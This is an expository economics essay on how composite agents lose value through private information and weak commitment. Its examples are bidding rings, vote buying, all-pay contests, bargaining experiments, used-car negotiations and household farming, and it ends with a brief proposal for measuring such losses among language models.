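Bidders who collude in an auction are called a ring, and the sealed contest they hold among themselves is called a knockout. The simple knockout between the two buyers works because their values come from the same distribution. If some members of a ring are stronger than others, dividing the gains equally can give a weak member more than it contributes, so the others may prefer to exclude it. The ring can instead pay members more the higher they bid in the knockout, but this rewards them for exaggerating their values.

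*A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) describes a ring of stamp dealers that used such a rule. The highest knockout bid became the limit up to which the ring's agent would bid in the real auction. If the ring won the lot, the knockout winner made side payments to the other members whose knockout bids exceeded the price. The ring bought one lot for $6,750 after knockout bids of $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100. The winner kept half of the $750 difference between the price and the third bid, and the second and third bidders split the other half, receiving $187.50 each. The winner also paid the second bidder half of the $500 difference between the second and third bids, which brought the second bidder's total to $437.50. The fourth bidder, whose bid was below the price, received nothing.

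Consider a dealer who values a lot at $800 and faces one other member in the knockout. Bidding $810 instead of $800 earns the dealer $5 more if the dealer loses the knockout and the ring buys the lot for less than $800. The higher bid can hurt the dealer only when someone else's bid falls between $800 and $810, which is rare, and then it costs at most $10. The dealer therefore profits from exaggerating slightly. Asker estimates that such a dealer bids $877. This raises the ring's chance of outbidding everyone outside it only from 44 percent to 44.6 percent.

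Now suppose the other member values the lot at $700 and bids less than $850 in the knockout, and a collector outside the ring values it at $850. Nobody else will pay more than $700. In the real auction, the collector drops out at $850, and the agent, whose limit is $877, wins. The dealer pays $850 for a lot worth $800 to the dealer and $700 to the other member.

If the dealers had bid separately and honestly, the collector would have won at $800. Because of the ring, the seller receives $50 more, the dealer loses $50, and the collector misses a gain of $50. The seller did nothing to arrange this. If the collector had valued the lot at $900, the collector would have won it but paid $877 instead of $800.

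If the dealer could choose a new limit after the knockout, the side payment would discourage bidding. For example, if the other member had bid $850 in the knockout, the dealer would owe half the difference between $850 and the price. The dealer's best limit would then fall to $750, and the ring would miss lots worth buying. Asker suggests that the inflated limits also stabilised the ring, since no member would want to bid against it from outside.

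### What the stamp dealers lost and gained

The ring had 11 members and operated in North America, mostly at New York auction houses, for 15 to 20 years. It ended in 1997 after a dealer outside the ring alerted the authorities. A taxi driver collected the members' bids and usually bid on the ring's behalf. Asker analysed records from one year, which cover 1,781 lots in 11 sales and include the knockout bids and side payments.

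The records don't show what the stamps were worth to the dealers, so Asker inferred the values by working out which ones would make the observed bids optimal. He could do this reliably only for lots on which exactly two members had bid.

| Estimate for lots the ring won | Value | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wins in which the ring paid more than the lot was worth to the knockout winner | 19 percent | 4 to 21 percent |
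| Average benefit per win from reduced competition | $37 | $23 to $82 |
| Average loss per win from overpaying | $10 | $1 to $15 |
| Average net gain per win | $26 | $16 to $74 |

On the central estimates, the ring captured 72 percent of what a perfectly organised ring would have gained. Its members got worse terms than a single agent would have, but did better than if they had competed. The exact share is uncertain because the intervals are wide, and Asker's model assumes that the members' values were independent.

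Anyone who took the bids as true values would also overestimate the harm to sellers, putting their average loss at $74 per lot the ring won. Asker estimates the loss at between $27 and $37, because the ring sometimes pushed prices up. He thinks bidders outside the ring probably lost at least as much as the sellers did.

Weak members received most of the ring's gains, roughly $22 of about $27 per win. One of them testified that his objective was to "make money from these people" rather than to buy stamps. Another member left because he thought the ring's inflated bids made him pay too much.

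Private information accounts for only part of the ring's losses. Asker cites a result by Mailath and Zemsky that members with different distributions of values can collude efficiently. But their scheme requires knowing all the distributions, and Asker knew of no practical way to carry it out. The dealers had hundreds of lots to divide and chose a rule they could apply quickly. For rings that hold the knockout after the real auction, however, Lopomo, Marshall and Marx proved that no scheme with balanced side payments avoids inefficiency.

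### Buying votes for almost nothing

Some outsiders can turn subagents against each other even when nobody has a secret. Majority voting let an outsider lead P, Q and R through a cycle and charge them fees along the way. It also lets her buy a decision that all three oppose. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if the reward she offers for a vote can depend on whether that vote decides the result.

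Suppose P, Q and R would each lose 1 if a proposal passed, and two yes votes are enough to pass it. The outsider promises each of them 1.01 for a yes vote that decides the result and 0.01 for any other yes vote. P considers three cases:

- If Q and R both vote yes, the proposal passes anyway, and P gains 0.01 by voting yes.
- If only one of them votes yes, P's yes vote decides the result. P loses 1 and receives 1.01.
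- If neither votes yes, the proposal fails anyway, and P again gains 0.01 by voting yes.

P therefore votes yes whatever the others do. Q and R reason the same way, so the proposal passes with three votes. Since no single vote decided the result, the outsider pays only 0.03, and the subagents jointly lose 2.97. She never has to pay the 1.01, but the subagents must believe that she would.

Dal Bó traces the inefficiency to the fact that each voter ignores the harm its yes vote may do to the other two. The free capture disappears if voters can collude, if each loses something by casting the wrong vote whatever the result, or if the outsider can't make her payments depend on enough details of the vote. Vetoes also protect the subagents in this example. If the proposal needed all three votes, each yes vote would be decisive once the others had voted yes, so the outsider would have to pay 3.03,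 more than the subagents lose.

An outsider who can't reward decisive votes separately can still exploit the same weakness, but at a higher price. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find that the outsider's cheapest way to guarantee the result is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because it expects the proposal to pass however it votes.

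For example, suppose each subagent's loss is private and uniform on 0 to 1, and the outsider offers each of them b for a yes vote. If the other two accept whenever their losses are below x, the third subagent's vote is decisive with probability 2x(1 − x). A subagent with loss x is then indifferent if b equals 2x²(1 − x), which is at most 8/27. If the outsider offers slightly more than 8/27 and all three use the same cutoff, no cutoff below 1 is an equilibrium, so everybody accepts. She pays about 0.89 in total, while the subagents lose 1.50 on average. To guarantee the result by bribing only two of them, she would have to pay 2 in total, because each would be decisive whenever the other accepted.

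Louis-Sidois and Musolff also compare ways to set up a committee. Diverse members and a demanding majority requirement together make a committee more expensive to buy. Larger size, transparent voting rules and voting in sequence make it cheaper.

### Paying for a prize that only one can win

An outsider can also make subagents compete for a prize and keep what the loser pays. Suppose she offers one prize that two subagents each value at 1, and both know this. Each pays her an amount of its choice, and the one that pays more gets the prize. In equilibrium, each picks its payment uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A subagent that pays x wins with probability x, so its expected gain is x − x = 0.

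The subagents pay 1 in total on average, the full value of the prize, and half of the time they pay more. A single agent would pay almost nothing.

How much the composite loses depends on who owned the prize before. If the outsider owned it, the subagents are on average no worse off than without her, but they get much worse terms than a single agent would. Suppose instead that a firm has set aside money for one of two departments, and an official who decides which one gets it accepts payments from both. Without her, the firm could have tossed a coin and kept the whole 1. The departments now spend 1 on average to influence her decision, so the firm's expected loss is 1.

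### Secrets or missing agreements

To separate the effect of private information from that of missing agreements, suppose the two subagents value the prize differently, with each value uniform on 0 to 1. If each knows both values, the subagent with the higher value expects to gain the difference between them and the other expects to gain nothing, so their joint gain averages 1/3. If the values are private, a subagent with value v pays v²/2 and expects to gain v²/2, so keeping the values private leaves the average joint gain at 1/3.

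With a binding agreement, the subagents could hold a knockout in which the winner pays the loser a third of its value and then pays the outsider next to nothing. They would gain 2/3 on average, twice as much as before, without knowing each other's values. The next table makes the same comparison for the other outsiders. In the vote, the outsider still promises extra for decisive votes, but each subagent's loss is now drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

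| Outsider's rules | Subagents act separately | Binding agreement, values private | Binding agreement, values known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction with a minimum price of 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/24 | 5/24 |
| Contract signed before the buyers talk | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Contest in which the loser also pays | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Vote with extra pay for decisive votes | −1.47 | 0 | 0 |

Private information reduces the subagents' joint gain only under the seller's contract, where the loss is 1/12. In the other three cases, the subagents can recover their whole loss even if their values stay private, because some agreement suits every type. For instance, all three voters prefer to block the proposal, no matter how much each would lose.

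The agreements differ in how much enforcement they need. In the auction, a buyer who has accepted 0.049 to stay out has no reason to return, because the item is worth only 0.60 to that buyer and the other will bid up to 0.80. The agreement in the contest is less stable, since a subagent that has agreed to stay out could still take the prize with a very small payment. In the vote, the outsider's offer of 0.01 gives each subagent a reason to vote yes even if it trusts the other two to keep their promise to vote no.

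## Measured losses in bargaining experiments, households and AI systems

Even when they bargain as well as they can, S and B average a gain of 9/64 instead of the possible 1/6, a loss of a little under 16 percent. That figure assumes their values are uniformly distributed. Real parties might lose less because their values overlap less, or more because they bargain badly. To measure the loss, researchers need to know each party's private values, which they can assign in the laboratory but have to infer from people's behavior in the field.

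### Laboratory double auctions

In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter's subjects made bids that resembled the linear equilibrium and captured a large portion of the gains from trade overall. Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* that bidders can bid this way without working out an equilibrium. Suppose a quarter of buyers assume that asks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest assume that sellers make the same simple assumption about bids. With a value of 0.60, the first kind of buyer bids 0.40 and the second bids about 0.51. The average across all buyers is 0.48, which is B's equilibrium bid.

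Possajennikov and Saran's own experiment used costs and values for which private information doesn't have to cause any loss. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90, with equal probabilities. Every worthwhile trade takes place in the efficient equilibrium, where sellers ask 30 if their cost is 10 and 70 if it is 70, and buyers bid 30 if their value is 30 and 70 if it is 90.

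The subjects still missed some of these trades. The efficient equilibrium is fragile, because a seller with a cost of 10 expects to gain 30 whether it asks 30 or 70. A buyer with a value of 30 gains nothing from the trades it makes. The subjects were already using a procedure that could have avoided the loss, so the loss came from how they bid.

In some sessions, subjects knew that their opponent might be a computer that always bid or asked its true value. In theory, even a small share of such truthful traders eliminates the efficient equilibrium. A buyer with a value of 30 has a reason to bid less than 30, because the seller might be a truthful one who asks 10. But in the experiment, efficiency did not fall, and the human subjects misstated their values about as much as before. Possajennikov and Saran think a model of gradual learning describes this behaviour better than equilibrium does.

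They also found that subjects were honest more often when they had to state their values in the same game instead of submitting bids and asks, but the difference was too small to change efficiency. In the experiments described in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, people kept shading their bids even when honesty was strictly the best strategy whatever the other side did. An incentive-compatible procedure may therefore perform worse than the theory predicts if the subagents are people who expect every negotiation to reward exaggeration.

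### What talking adds

Subjects do better when they can talk before bidding. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that communication raised efficiency above equilibrium levels, especially when people met face to face. The paper attributes this to "dyadic" strategies, in which the pair settles on a single price that reflects both values. If S and B did this, they would tell each other their values, 0.50 and 0.60, both submit 0.55, and trade. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in the same kind of game, and also found that talking helped.

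These results seem to conflict with the revelation principle, which implies that talking can't raise the average joint gain above the second best if everyone plays an equilibrium and cares only about their own payoff. Some subjects must have departed from these assumptions, perhaps by telling the truth when lying would have earned them more. Saran, in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, explains the results by assuming that a small share of traders always reveal their values and say they are keen to trade. Strategic traders then have a reason to moderate their claims, because a very tough stance could lose them a favourable deal with an honest trader.

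In Possajennikov and Saran's experiment, face-to-face talk also raised efficiency, but some subjects still lied about their values and failed to agree on worthwhile trades. Some lies do more damage than others. In the running example, if S claims that its value is 0.58 and B honestly reports 0.60, they can still trade at 0.59, which gives S most of the gain. If S claims 0.65, no price is acceptable under both reports, so they don't trade.

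These games had no outsider who could profit from a missed trade. But the honesty that helps a pair beat the second best can also make its members vulnerable. Under the patched procedure, for example, an honest S lost money to the bettor.

### Used-car dealers

Outside the laboratory, a failed negotiation isn't necessarily a missed gain. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) report that 44 percent of the bargaining sessions in their data from eBay's German site succeeded. In some of the sessions that failed, the seller may have valued the item more than the buyer did and so been right to keep it.

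*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) separates the two kinds of failure in the wholesale used-car market. The data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010. The sellers were car dealers and large institutions such as banks and rental companies, and the buyers were dealers. Each seller set a secret minimum price before an ascending auction. If the highest bid was below that minimum, the auction house usually phoned the seller, who could accept the bid, walk away or ask for more. If the seller asked for more, the auction house relayed offers between the two sides by phone until one of them accepted or gave up.

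Larsen estimates the buyers' values from the auction prices and uses the sellers' first replies to set limits on the sellers' values. A seller who accepts an offer must value the car at no more than that amount, and a seller who walks away must value it at no less. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value the car at more or less than the offer. The table shows the resulting estimates for negotiations over cars that dealers were selling.

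| Procedure | Expected joint gain | Probability of trade |
|---|---|---|
| First best | $2,442 to $5,045 | 82 to 87 percent |
| Second best | $2,397 to $5,029 | 70 to 83 percent |
| Seller makes a single final offer | $2,344 to $4,999 | 63 to 80 percent |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993 to $3,933 | 65 percent |

The ranges are wide because the replies don't reveal the sellers' exact values, but Larsen can estimate the differences between procedures more precisely. Moving from the first best to the second best costs $9 to $59 per negotiation, or at most about 2.4 percent of the possible gain. Actual bargaining loses $422 to $1,139, or 17 to 23 percent. For cars sold by large institutions, the loss is 12 to 20 percent. In roughly half of the dealers' failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Larsen compares these losses with the 14 percent loss that Ambrus and colleagues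 estimated for ransom negotiations with pirates.

The unavoidable loss is much smaller than in the running example because the buyer values the car more than the seller does in at least 82 percent of negotiations, compared with half for S and B. Assuming uniform values therefore overstates the loss that private information makes unavoidable in this market. But the parties also fall short of the second best, so assuming that they reach it understates their actual loss.

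Larsen considers several reasons for the remaining loss. The dealers may be playing a bad equilibrium, alternating offers may be wasteful in any equilibrium, or a more efficient procedure may be too difficult to explain and run. Many of these problems might disappear if the dealers knew each other's values, so private information may cause much more of the loss than the small part that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem explains.

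Having the seller make a single final offer would recover most of the missing gain, bringing the joint gain close to the second best. But the buyers' average gain would fall from $822–$845 to $474–$649, so they would have a reason to object.

Holding an auction before the negotiation also helps. Larsen estimates that a seller who bargained with a randomly chosen bidder instead of the highest one would lose 39 to 45 percent of the possible joint gain with that bidder. The auction brings the seller a buyer who is likely to want the car more, and it sets a minimum for the final price.

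The auction house is an outsider to these deals, but it earns more when they go through because most of its revenue comes from fees on completed sales. Neither the auction house nor the dealers capture the missing gain. The house's choice of mediators seems to affect how many deals close. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, analysed tens of thousands of these phone negotiations and found that high-performing mediators were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers. Effective mediators helped the parties agree faster, but did not push those who disagreed to keep negotiating. The auction house therefore resembles a broker who shares in the gains from trade, rather than someone running a money pump.

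### Husbands and wives on separate plots

A household is closer to a composite agent than two car dealers are, because its members share resources and expect to keep living together. Many economic models assume that couples bargain efficiently, since they know each other well and can reward or punish each other for years. In *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1995) tested this assumption on farms in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives often grow the same crop on separate plots.

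For the survey, interviewers visited 150 households in six villages about every ten days. Udry used three seasons of data, from 1981 to 1983, covering 4,655 plots. He compared men's and women's plots within the same household that were planted with the same crop in the same year, adjusting for size, soil, slope and location. Yields on women's plots were lower by about 30 percent of the average yield. Similar plots should have produced similar yields if the household used its resources efficiently.

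Udry found no significant difference in how men and women turned inputs into crops, but the women's plots received much less male labour and almost no manure. Each additional load of manure on a plot adds less to the harvest than the one before, so moving some from a husband's plot to his wife's would have increased their total harvest.

He calculates that rearranging labour and fertiliser in this way would raise the output of the affected crops by 5.89 percent on average. The published version, Udry (1996), gives the loss as about 6 percent. Better allocation across households in the same village would raise output by about 13 percent, so families avoided some of the losses that neighbours incurred.

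The women's plots were no worse on the survey's measures of soil and slope, so these don't explain the lower yields. The plots were also smaller, which usually went with higher yields. The gap persisted on plots within 100 metres of the home, so walking to distant fields can't account for it. But Udry can't rule out differences in land quality that the survey didn't measure. He found no significant gap in the Sahelian region, the poorest part of the country.

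Udry suggests that the uneven allocation is due mainly to weak commitment, since a woman who kept lending land to her husband might eventually lose her claim to it. Spouses also find it hard to agree on how much work one has done for the other, and accounts from the region describe conflicts over this. This second problem involves private information about effort, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns private information about values. Both explanations are hypotheses, because Udry's data show the uneven allocation more firmly than its cause.

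He doesn't report any outsider who captured the missing output. The villages had almost no hired labour or rented land, and the insecure land rights that may deter a wife from lending land to her husband also deter loans between households. If a neighbour borrows a plot for several years, the original household can gradually lose control of it. Here the fear of exploitation may cause the inefficiency, whereas in the coherence argument the inefficiency comes first and makes exploitation possible.

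Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) applied Udry's approach to extended and nuclear families and rejected efficiency for both. In nuclear families, however, individually farmed plots had yields close to those of collectively farmed ones. Studies of what households buy have been more favourable to efficiency. Udry cites research with Canadian and Taiwanese data that rejects treating a household as one person but does not reject efficiency. Household members can therefore have conflicting goals without visibly wasting resources.

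### What spouses can observe

Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, varied what husbands and wives in the Philippines could see and discuss. The subjects were current or former clients of a rural bank and their spouses. Each received about a day's wage, which they could deposit in a bank account or take as consumption. Some of the consumption came as gift certificates that only one person could use, and only for a limited time, so a spouse could not easily reverse the decision.

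Ashraf assigned each couple at random to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the spouses could do | What men tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Each decided without knowing what the other received or chose. | Deposit the money in their own account |
| Public | Both knew the payments and options, but decided without talking. | Commit the money to their own consumption |
| Negotiation | They talked first and could see each other's decisions immediately. | Deposit the money in their wife's account |

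Men whose wives controlled the household's savings responded most strongly. Women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved like these men, although women had initially seemed to respond less. Ashraf concludes that control over money matters more than gender.

She describes marriage in this setting as an informal contract in which the husband hands over his earnings and the wife manages the budget. The arrangement can benefit him, and most husbands in her surveys said they would spend the money if they held it. But when he receives extra pay, he may prefer to keep it. Holding back small amounts in this way is called *kupit* in Tagalog.

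Private information and weak commitment combine here. Secrecy matters only because the husband cannot bind himself to hand over every payment, and he could not act on his temptation to break the agreement if his wife could see every payment and stop him from spending it. In the public condition, she knew about the money, but he could still spend it before she had a say.

Avoiding the shared budget can waste part of the money. Suppose a husband receives 10 and expects only 3 to go towards things he wants if he hands it over to his wife. A certificate for 10 is worth 7 to him because he can't choose freely how to use it. He takes the certificate, although both spouses would be better off if he kept 8 in cash and gave her 2, because he can't rely on keeping the 8 if she may claim it once she sees the cash. Ashraf's results are consistent with such a loss, but its size can't be inferred from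 participants' choices.

An outsider could profit by selling things that are hard to return. Ashraf mentions a bar where a husband might spend extra pay on his way home. In the experiment, however, the outsider gave money away. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making in the Philippines* (2014) warns that programmes that give spouses different information about household income may create reasons to hide money. Someone who controls that information can therefore change how a couple uses its money, even without making a profit.

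### Language models and single networks

Language models with separate budgets could play the double auction much as people do. An experimenter could assign their values, record their bids and calculate the gains they missed. If the values were uniformly distributed and the models reached the second best, about 500 pairs would be enough to estimate the average loss with a standard error about a tenth of its size. This would measure losses in a composite made of separate models, but it would not show whether parts of a single network have different goals or hide information from each other.

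Tests of one model's consistency, such as the one Andrews proposes, don't settle this either, because an inconsistency could come from one unreliable process as easily as from two subagents that disagree. A composite can also avoid a Dutch book and still waste resources, as S and B do when they use the double auction.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo describe a single network as several subagents, but they prove results about combining probability distributions and don't measure a bargaining loss. They also don't test whether an outsider can exploit an internally divided AI system, and neither does Andrews.

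Such a test would have to identify parts of the network that pursue different goals and find out what each part can learn about the others. The researcher could then let an outsider make offers, and compare what the parts jointly achieve with and without those offers. If the parts could read each other's goals, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would not apply, and any loss would need another explanation, such as the weak commitment that Udry suspects in farming households.
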